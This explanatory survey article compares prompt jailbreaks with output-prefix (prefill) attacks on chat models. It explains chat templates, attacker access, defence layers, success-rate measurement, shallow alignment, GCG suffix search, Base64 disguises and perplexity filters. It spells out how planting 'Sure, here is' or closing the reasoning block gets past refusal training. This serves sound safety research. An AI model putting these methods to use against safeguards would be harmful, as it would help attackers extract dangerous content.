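# Prompt jailbreaks and output-prefix attacks on language models

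## What each attack controls and what stands in its way

Developers give chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a method of getting an answer anyway. Jailbreaks that work through text alone fall into two families, according to where the attacker writes. In a prompt attack, the attacker rewrites the request, or the conversation leading up to it, until the model answers. In a prefix attack, the attacker can leave the request unchanged and instead writes the opening words of the model's reply, typically something like "Sure, here is", which the model then continues.

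Research on both attacks dates back to 2023. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early systematic account of prompt attacks. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) traces the prefix attack to 2023 work by Vega and colleagues, and notes that it has since been studied far less than prompt attacks.

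### A chat is one sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Chat adds formatting to this process. According to *Chat templates*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for a popular library for running models, the software joins a list of messages, each with a role and some content, into a single sequence. Special tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is.

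System text usually comes first (the operator's standing instructions), then the user's message, then the assistant header, the special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. The header matters more than it looks. If the software leaves it out, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, break the input for a single exchange into six pieces, in this order:

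$$x = [\text{open}]\,[\text{user}]\;m\;[\text{close}]\,[\text{open}]\,[\text{assistant}]$$

Here $m$ is what the user typed, "open" and "close" stand for the tokens that begin and end a message, and "user" and "assistant" are the role labels. The software normally supplies everything except $m$.

Models that reason before answering write the reasoning in the same sequence as the request and the answer. OpenAI's (2025) format for its gpt-oss models has an "analysis" channel for reasoning and a "final" channel for the answer. When asked for 2 + 2, the model writes a short note in the analysis channel, closes that message, opens another assistant header and then writes the answer. The answer therefore depends on the reasoning just as it depends on the request.

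If $y_t$ is the response token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it, the model $M$ supplies

$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This expression does not depend on who wrote $y_{<t}$. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) point out in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* that the model also keeps no memory between calls. The software resubmits the whole conversation each time, so a caller can submit text the model never produced as if it were the model's earlier output.

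Position after the header still carries information, because chat training teaches the model what the labels mean. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, interpret the assistant label as "this is my own output, trust and continue". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found some direct evidence for this by placing identical text in an assistant, a user or a system message. In 13 of 25 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run), the internal representations distinguished the assistant version from the others, regardless of who had written the text. When asked who wrote the message, one of these models, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others. The other 12 models showed neither this internal distinction nor the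 ability to recognise their own messages. A prefix attack probably needs neither, since every model of this kind conditions on the words already in the response.

Models can sometimes recognize planted text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat-trained models are noticeably more certain about the next token when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested recognition using harmless preferences, such as independent games versus blockbusters. They planted text arguing for the option a model normally rejects, then asked the model whether someone had inserted it. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged its own untouched text. Stronger questioning raised detection to 95% for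 planted reasoning. Whether a model flagged an insertion was only weakly related to whether the model departed from the inserted text, so a model can go along with text that it would identify as inserted if asked.

### The two attacks defined

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt $P$ by submitting a modified prompt $P'$. Written for the whole input, a prompt attack replaces $x$ with $x'$, and the model produces every token of the response, starting with

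$$y_1 \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x').$$

In a prefix attack, in the notation of Struppek and colleagues, the attacker fixes the first $k$ response tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model's own writing starts one token later:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

The number $k$ can be small or large. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) distinguishes a short fixed prefill, such as an affirmative opening, from a deep prefill of several sentences or part of an answer. An attacker can also plant the tokens in the model's reasoning instead of its answer.

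Wei and colleagues used the mild example of asking what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. Normally, the software wraps the question in the chat format, and refusal training makes the model likely to open with something like "I can't help" and then decline. A prompt attacker disguises the question or surrounds it with other instructions. One 2023 attack wrote it in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64, but its refusal training had apparently not covered it. The model still wrote the whole reply itself. A prefix attacker asks the question plainly and puts "Sure, here is" after the assistant header. If each word and the comma count as one token, $k$ is 4, and the model chooses tokens freely only from the fifth onward.

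| Part of the sequence | Ordinary exchange | Prompt attack | Prefix attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| System text | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| User's message | User: plain question | **Attacker: altered question** | Attacker: plain question |
| Assistant header | Software | Software | Software |
| First $k$ response tokens | Model: start of a refusal | Model: start of an answer, if the attack works | **Attacker: "Sure, here is"** |
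| Rest of the response | Model | Model | Model |

An attacker can of course do both at once, and some of the strongest attacks do.

The attack that Wei and colleagues call "prefix injection" is a prompt attack, despite its name. The user's message asks the model to begin its reply with certain words. The model has to produce those words itself, and it can refuse at the first token. Wei and colleagues explain that the model first complies because the instruction looks harmless, and that a refusal is then unlikely to follow the cheerful opening. An output-prefix attack skips the first step and relies on the second. The wording of the opening also mattered in prefix injection, since GPT-4 no longer gave harmful answers when the requested opening was "Hello!"

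A made-up earlier reply also counts as a prompt attack if it is complete, because the model then begins a fresh response and writes its first word. Ye and colleagues built a harder case, in which the user's message contains fake reasoning in the style of the target model. They trained a probe (a simple classifier on the model's internal activations) to tell which role the model assigns to a piece of text. In gpt-oss-20b, reasoning-style text scored 85% as the model's own reasoning even inside a user message. This is still a prompt attack by the definitions above, because the attacker has written nothing after the header. But the probe result suggests that the labels separate the two attacks more cleanly in the software than inside the model.

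### Who can write where

Someone typing into a chat website controls the user's message and little else. Wei and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, who can't change the system text or the message history and so can only use prompt attacks.

A program that calls a model through an API (the interface by which software sends requests to a hosted model) can usually write the system text and the earlier messages as well, including messages under the assistant's name. It can mount a prefix attack only if the provider supports prefill, which lets the caller leave the last assistant message unfinished for the model to continue. Some providers accept an unfinished message, and others ignore or reject it. Prefill also has legitimate uses. For example, a developer who wants a reply in a strict data format can write its first few characters to keep the model to that format. *Prefill-level Jailbreak*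 (2025) writes the model's output as $\mathcal{M}(q)$ when the attacker chooses only a query $q$, and as $\mathcal{M}(q, p)$ when the attacker uses prefill to choose an opening $p$ as well. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters and almost no computing power. Brůna and colleagues assume only an API account and knowledge of the message format, which any ordinary customer has.

A person who runs an open-weight model themselves controls the entire sequence, with no provider to restrict what they do. In Hugging Face's library, a single setting removes the end marker from the last message so that the model continues it. The same setting can make the model continue the reasoning field instead. The person can also alter the model's parameters to remove refusal altogether. Struppek and colleagues used a publicly available version of Gemma 3 altered in this way to write most of their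 planted openings.

### The layers of defence

A harmful request to a hosted model may meet up to five obstacles, and each works on different text.

1. The input filter is a separate check on what the caller sends. A prompt attack may have to disguise the request from it as well as from the model. A prefix attack on its own sends the request undisguised, which ought to make this filter's job easier. Whether the filter also reads the planted opening depends on how the operator built it, and Brůna and colleagues recommend that it screen any prefix and reasoning that the caller supplies.

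2. Refusal training acts inside the model, through the probability of each next token, so the whole sequence so far can influence it: system text, request and any words already in the response. If the training mainly changed the first few tokens of a response (shallow alignment), a prefix attack steps over the part where it is strongest.

3. Reasoning before the answer gives the model a stretch of its own text in which to identify a request as harmful, and it draws on everything earlier in the sequence. Prefill can remove this layer entirely. In Hugging Face's library, writing the start of the answer closes the reasoning block before the model has produced anything, so the model cannot continue inside it. An attacker who can write to the reasoning field can fill it with an argument for complying.

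4. The output filter checks what the model produces, during generation or afterwards. It can catch a harmful answer however the attacker obtained it. Its reach depends on whether the operator passes it only the new text or also the planted opening and the hidden reasoning.

5. Access rules concern who may use which feature. An API that rejects unfinished assistant messages blocks that route to a prefix attack without examining a word of content, and does nothing about prompt attacks. In time such a rule can act before all the other layers, since the request never reaches the model.

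When a model runs on a user's own machine, refusal training and reasoning are the only layers of defense left. The filters are separate programs that a local user can switch off, as Struppek and colleagues point out, and the access rules no longer apply either. Prefix attacks therefore matter most for open-weight models, and a result on such a model is weak evidence about a hosted service with all five layers in place.

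### How researchers count a success

The standard measure is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that a judge counts as harmful. The requests come from published benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 and StrongREJECT 313; ClearHarm has 179, chosen to be unambiguously harmful and concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the judge as a function of the response and the original request, before any rewriting, that returns 1 or 0. With $n$ requests $q_i$, up to $K$ tries at each, and $y_{it}$ for the response to request $i$ on try $t$, the usual rate is

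$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big].$$

Both $J$ and $K$ can move the result enormously.

The crudest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Other judges are classifiers trained for the task or general language models given written instructions. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, the judge marks whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The score is $(1-r)(s+c-2)/8$, so a non-refusal rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75.

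Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight prompt attacks on three small open-weight models and compared judges. Phrase matching counted translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong as successful 96.0% of the time, while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted it as successful 2.7% of the time. The results differed partly because one model merely translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 final responses, which is not a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

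Judges that look stricter can instead understate jailbreak success. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters can do so by a factor of more than twenty, because they classify compliant answers as evasion. On one set of responses, they identified no compliant answers, although human annotators found many.

The number of tries matters just as much. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect without any attack by sending Llama 2, a model from 2023, 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times each. The success rate was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by the language-model judge.

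Studies of prefix attacks often allow many tries. In one condition, *Sockpuppetting* (2026) counts a request as broken if any of three planted openings works. Struppek and colleagues used 23 kinds of opening in five variants each, or 115 tries per request. They also gave the models 115 tries with no prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests at least once. We would learn almost nothing about which attack is stronger by comparing a prefix attack's best-of-115 rate with a prompt attack's single-try rate.

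The chance of a judging error also grows with the number of tries. A judge that wrongly rates 1% of harmless responses as harmful, independently each time, would report a false success for about 69% of requests after 115 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises this concern and adds that judges become less reliable on the unusual text that jailbreaks produce. Struppek and colleagues guard against false successes in part by counting a success only when two different judge models both rate the response harmful.

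Prefix attacks are also harder to score because the attacker writes part of the response. A deep prefill may contain several harmful sentences, and a judge that reads them could attribute them to the model. Struppek and colleagues and Brůna and colleagues both withhold the attacker's text from the judge, so their success rates measure only what the model added. Brůna and colleagues also use a middle grade for responses that begin to comply and then break off, and leave these out of the success rate. One author rescored 100 responses by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 92 of them.

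## What the probabilities of the first words show

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that prompt attacks and prefix attacks largely exploit one weakness, shallow alignment, in which refusal training mostly changes the words a model is likely to open with and leaves the rest of the response roughly as it was. If they are right, getting a model past its usual opening should tend to produce a harmful answer, whether the attacker writes a different opening or gets the model to write one.

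The experiments used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. Each has a chat version with refusal training and a base version trained only to continue text.

### A few words of refusal go a long way

The chat models nearly always began their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

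To measure how much those few words affected the response, Qi and colleagues ran a prefix attack in reverse. They gave the harmful requests to the base models, began each response with the start of a refusal and let the model continue. GPT-4 rated each result from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Planted opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
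| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these openings, a base model with no refusal training was about as safe as the chat models were with no planted opening, when they gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. This is because the base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining to do something rarely go on to do it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that refusal training raises the probability of refusals the model could already write, without removing its ability to write harmful content.

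A developer could therefore take a shortcut and get most of the visible safety just by making a few opening words more likely. Qi and colleagues examined the models' probabilities to find out whether developers' training had actually done this.

### Comparing a chat model with its base

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two models' next-token probabilities are. For a chat model and its base, at position $t$ of a response, it is

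$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the models agree exactly, and it grows when the chat model favours tokens that the base model thought unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat model starts a refusal with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.2. Treating everything else as a single alternative, $D_1$ is about 1.5. If the two models later give the next step of a harmful answer probabilities of 0.85 and 0.9, the divergence there is only about 0.01.

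Qi and colleagues computed this divergence at each token of harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had given to the HEx-PHI requests. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were much like those of a model that had never learned to refuse.

They then started the chat models' responses with the first $k$ tokens of these harmful answers. As $k$ grew, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2's chat model, the rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10 and 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens.

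This experiment is better evidence for shallow alignment than the divergence curve. The curve compares a base model with a chat model, and chat training changes tone and layout as well as refusals. Qi and colleagues note that earlier researchers had seen the difference between base and chat models shrink over the length of a response in work unrelated to safety, so one would expect a falling curve from chat training in general. Only the planted tokens show that the model's safe behaviour weakens as the divergence falls.

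Qi and colleagues also found support in fine-tuning attacks, which insert no text. Training Llama-2's chat model further on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. When they ran the full training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A weak penalty applied equally to all tokens barely reduced it (86.2%). Protecting the first few tokens was enough to preserve most of the refusals, which strongly suggests that the refusals depended mainly on those tokens.

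### A toy calculation

To see what shallow alignment implies for the two attacks, split a harmful answer into two steps. Let $a$ be the chance that the response opens with something other than a refusal, and let $h$ be the chance that harm follows such an opening. If refusals never turn harmful, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = a \times h.$$

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training drives the first token of a harmful answer to probability 0 but leaves the remaining tokens at probability 1. The model then looks perfectly safe, but an attacker who supplies that first token gets the rest of the answer.

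This example uses less extreme, made-up values. A plain request has $a = 0.01$ and $h = 0.8$. A prompt attack raises $a$ to 0.6. In a prefix attack, the attacker writes the opening, so $a = 1$. The last column repeats the calculation for a model in which $h$ is only 0.1.

| | $a$ | Harm if $h = 0.8$ | Harm if $h = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Prompt attack | 0.6 | 48% | 6% |
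| Prefix attack | 1 | 80% | 10% |

Lowering $h$ weakens both attacks by the same factor of eight. Recovery training is meant to do this by teaching a model to return to refusal after a harmful start. Lowering $a$ is much less useful. If a developer trained the model against this particular prompt attack until $a$ fell from 0.6 to 0.06, the attack's success rate would fall from 48% to 4.8%, but the prefix attack would still succeed 80% of the time.

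An ordinary safety test would miss most of this. With plain requests, the two models in the table differ by 0.7 percentage points, and a tester could easily call both safe.

### Why training leaves the later words alone

Developers usually train refusals in two ways, and Qi and colleagues explain why neither teaches the model much about the middle of a response. In supervised training, the model imitates example answers, and people don't naturally write examples that give the first two steps of a harmful recipe and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a penalty for harmful ones. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it rarely receives a penalty for what follows one.

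The toy model quantifies the second point. A small cut in $a$ reduces harm in proportion to $h$, and a small cut in $h$ reduces harm in proportion to $a$. Early in training, with $a$ at 0.9 and $h$ at 0.8, equal cuts to either one reduce harm by about the same amount. Once $a$ has fallen to 0.01, cutting $a$ reduces harm 80 times as much as cutting $h$ by the same amount, so there is little incentive to fix what comes after the opening.

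Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a general version. Let $H_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. Young shows that the training signal from position $t$, when the aim is to reduce expected harm, is

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\big(H_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The covariance asks whether the choice of the next token makes any difference to the eventual harm. If a response has already gone so far that every continuation is equally harmful, or equally harmless, $H_t$ doesn't vary and the signal is exactly zero. Young calls the point where harm is settled the harm horizon. The average outside the covariance runs over openings as often as the model actually writes them, which is the same reason Qi and colleagues gave for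 reinforcement learning.

The theorem implies that more data or longer training of the same kind wouldn't make alignment deeper, and that developers would have to change the objective, for example by rewarding recovery from planted harmful text. But it treats the prompt as fixed and assumes that a response's harmfulness is settled at one sharp point, which is seldom true of real responses. It also describes which positions in a response training affects, which isn't quite the same as how the model behaves, because a base model might already be safe at some later positions.

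The reward data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the features that distinguish a preferred response from a rejected one are often concentrated in the early tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different explanation, which also covers supervised training. A refusal in a training example may be hundreds of tokens long, but after "I cannot fulfill your request", the base model can already predict much of the rest, and a model learns little from text it already predicts well. The researchers measured this predictability in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled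 off. Their proof assumes that this probability approaches 1. The measured values were nearer 0.5, which is high for open-ended prose but means that the proof describes an idealised case.

The same tendency to continue whatever is under way suggests that the weakness isn't limited to the first few tokens. Lyu and colleagues planted part of a refusal, cut it off at a random point and added a short piece of a harmful answer, which is still a prefix attack as defined here. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In a Llama-2 chat model with extra training on plain refusals, planting 25 harmful tokens succeeded 76.6% of the time inside a refusal and 75.3% of the time at the start of the response, so position made almost no difference. An opening refusal protects the response only as long as nothing later contradicts it. This is left out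 of the toy model, where refusals are assumed never to turn harmful.

### Why optimised suffixes aim at the opening

The best evidence that some prompt attacks exploit the same weakness is the way researchers search for them. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced an attack that leaves the harmful request intact and appends a string of tokens, often gibberish, to the end. A program finds this suffix $s$ by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that bring it closer to

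$$\max_{s}\; P_M(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is the input with the suffix added and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Nothing in this objective mentions the harmful content itself. Zou and colleagues reasoned that there are many possible harmful answers, so it makes little sense to aim for one of them, and that a model which has started to agree will probably carry on.

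A prefix attack forces the response to start with the opening that the suffix search is meant to make likely. In the toy model, the search raises $a$ towards 1, while the prefix attack sets it to 1.

Zou and colleagues had already noticed that if the target is only the word "Sure", the search can succeed with a suffix that changes the subject, because the model will readily agree to do something else. Their target therefore repeats the original request. In the toy model, a badly chosen target raises $a$ and lowers $h$.

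*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) uses this trade-off to choose target openings. It selects them by how probable each opening already is for the model, which corresponds closely to $a$, and by how often a harmful answer follows when prefill forces that opening, which corresponds closely to $h$. On Llama-3, a 2024 model, changing the target without changing the suffix search raised the attack success rate from 16% to 70%. Generic affirmative openings often failed to produce harmful answers even when forced.

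### Prompts that change more than the opening

In the toy model, both attacks have the same $h$, so a prefix attack can never do worse than a prompt attack. But a real prompt can also change what follows the opening, because the altered request stays in context while the model writes every later token. If $h$ is 0.1 for the plain request, and a prompt raises $a$ to 0.6 and $h$ to 0.5, the prompt attack succeeds 30% of the time and a prefix attack on the plain request only 10%. Using the prompt and the planted opening together succeeds 50% of the time.

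Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which the usual search found a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a better than 60% chance of starting with the affirmative opening, about the value of $a$ in the toy calculation. The model then completed the answer harmlessly. They replaced the objective with one that samples whole responses, has a judge score their harmfulness and searches for suffixes that raise the score. This roughly doubled the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B. On a version of Llama 3 with a defence that acts on internal activations, it raised success from 2% to 50%. These results show that an affirmative opening is a poor stand-in for a harmful answer, although the improvement need not all come from $h$, because the new search can also find better openings.

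The link to the first words of the response is weaker still for prompts that people write by hand. The Base64 disguise, for example, apparently worked because refusal training had not covered requests in that form. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, use "shallow" to describe a problem closer to this one. They argue that models reject harmful requests without reasoning about them, and so miss harmful intent behind indirect wording. A model with that problem would comply with a disguised request even if refusal training had affected every token of its response.

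The divergence analysis can't show which explanation is right for a given prompt attack. Qi and colleagues ran it on plain requests followed by harmful answers, so it describes a model that has already begun to comply and doesn't show how a prompt got it to do so. It also can't distinguish a model that failed to recognise a harmful request from one that recognised it and complied anyway, because that requires measurements inside the model.

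The toy model also simplifies by treating $a$ and $h$ as averages over many requests. A model that avoids refusal on 1% of requests probably does so on the mildest ones, but a prefix attack forces the opening on every request, including those where the model is most likely to stop partway. A researcher who estimates $h$ from ordinary use could therefore get a value that is too high for a prefix attack.

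### Whether newer models are still shallow

Some later models seem to have a lower $h$. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-2 usually resisted suffix attacks by refusing, while Gemma-2, released in 2024, tended to start with the requested opening and then give an incomplete or useless answer. They took this as a sign that developers may have begun to extend safety training past the first words of the response.

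Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found a divergence curve of the same shape in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, and the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. Four planted tokens were enough for a 47.5% attack success rate on the chat model.

Their closer look at the differences also shows how little the curve has to do with safety as such. They listed the tokens that the base model favours more than the chat model. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count fell from about 45 to 35 over the course of responses to harmful requests, and from about 30 to 25 for harmless ones, so much of the decline would occur without any refusal training. (For this count they paired the Llama-3.1 base model with the Llama-3 chat model,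 and some of the difference may come from the change of version.)

A future model with a flatter curve wouldn't necessarily be safer. Young points out that a model uses the same parameters at every position, so training that targets the opening will also change later predictions. The late divergence can then be well above zero even if the model is no more likely than its base model to return to refusal. Young recommends measuring that likelihood directly by inserting harmful text of various lengths and recording how often the model starts to refuse.

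In the most recent of these analyses, *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) find the decisive words in a decision the model writes before its reply. They still describe current alignment as shallow, and argue that long conversations defeat it by making a compliant opening the natural next thing to say. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. They compared each model before and after this training, with the same instructions both times. The word probabilities diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the difference faded during the reply. When they overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, and a forced refusal produced a safe reply every time, even before training. An attacker who could write the decision would therefore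 probably have much the same power over the reply as one who plants "Sure, here is" in an ordinary chat model.

All of these measurements come from open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Computing the divergence requires the full next-token probabilities of both the chat model and its base, and the companies behind the leading hosted models don't release those. Outsiders can only try the attacks on those models and count how often they work.

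## Experiments with prompt attacks and the defence each was built to defeat

Most of the prompt attacks that researchers have tried since 2023 were built to defeat a particular defence. Some closely resemble prefix attacks because they act mainly on the opening words of the model's response, while others seem to keep the model, or a filter in front of it, from recognising the request.

### Two ways refusal training can fail

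Wei and colleagues proposed that refusal training fails in two ways, the first of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts safety in conflict with the other two. A larger model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. The reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI predecessor of GPT-4, included a penalty for moving too far from the base model, so safety competed with another objective even during safety training.

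The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns far more skills from its general training data than its refusal training covers, so it may be able to carry out requests in forms it never learned to refuse. The main example is a request encoded in Base64. The problem can grow with ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64 requests and gave harmful answers to 3% of them, while GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) later refined both ideas by mapping the domains of language that a model's training covers.

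Wei and colleagues tested their account with 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and labelled every response by hand.

| Change to the prompt | Harmful answers, GPT-4 | Harmful answers, Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Request for an enthusiastic opening | 22% | 0% |
| Request for the opening "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
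| Ban on the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

With only 32 requests, each response changes a rate by about three percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The large differences persisted on 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks. The same combination succeeded on 93% of these requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

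Asking a model in the user's message to begin with a set opening is a weak imitation of a prefix attack. Zou and colleagues ran a similar test by asking models to start with "Sure, here's". Over 388 harmful requests, this raised the success rate from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4 and from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5, but it never worked on two Claude models or Google's PaLM-2. These figures don't separate outright refusals from responses that gave the requested opening and then refused.

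Banning refusal wording also affects how the response opens, by making the usual first words of a refusal less likely. When Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions to encourage apologies and disclaimers, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers.

### Suffixes found by search

A model asked to begin its answer with a particular opening may not do so. Zou and colleagues' GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a much stronger method, which searches for a suffix that makes the same opening likely. The only defence it targets is refusal training. The search shortlists replacement tokens using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output, so the attacker needs the model's parameters. It then runs the model on 512 candidate suffixes, keeps the best one and repeats this 500 times, which takes about 256,000 runs for a 20-token suffix.

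GCG, run separately on each of 100 AdvBench requests, succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B's chat model. Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 requests at once. This suffix succeeded on 100 new requests 98% of the time with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2, so the shared suffix did better on Llama-2 than suffixes tailored to individual requests.

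The result that drew the most attention was that suffixes found on Vicuna and a related open-weight model transferred to hosted models whose parameters the researchers had never seen. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why OpenAI's models were much more vulnerable. Longer searches eventually made transfer worse because the suffix became too closely fitted to the models used to find it.

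Transfer looks much weaker on recent models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG suffixes found on Qwen3-4B on other models without a new search. The suffixes succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The low rates are more striking because the test used only tasks on which the suffix had already worked on Qwen3-4B. The paper studied prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. Developers train against that separately, so the figures are only indirect evidence about harmful requests from users. The test also did not measure how GPT-5 would fare against a suffix found on GPT-5 itself.

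*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) gives a reason to think that GCG does more than force an opening such as "Sure, here is", which an attacker could write directly after the assistant header. The experiment produced 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single AdvBench request. Most of them also worked on some other requests, although their strength varied widely. They also made prefix attacks more successful than random suffixes did. A prefix attack already fixes the opening, so a suffix that helps must be changing what the model writes after the opening. In the toy calculation, these suffixes raise $h$ as well as $a$, even though the search only targets the opening.

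### Prompts that pass a fluency filter

GCG has an obvious weakness, which is that its suffixes are usually gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, built an input filter around this. It measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\log \text{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

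A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that the filter would react to the suffix and not to the harmful request. Across five open-weight models, the filter caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could evade the filter by adding fluency to the search objective. Giving fluency enough weight to get nearly every prompt past the basic filter made the attack about as weak as sending the harmful request alone, and only 20% of the prompts got past a stricter version that checked ten tokens at a time. The basic filter also flagged about 6% of harmless requests, and the stricter one about 9%. They thought this was too many to block outright and suggested passing flagged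 prompts on to other checks.

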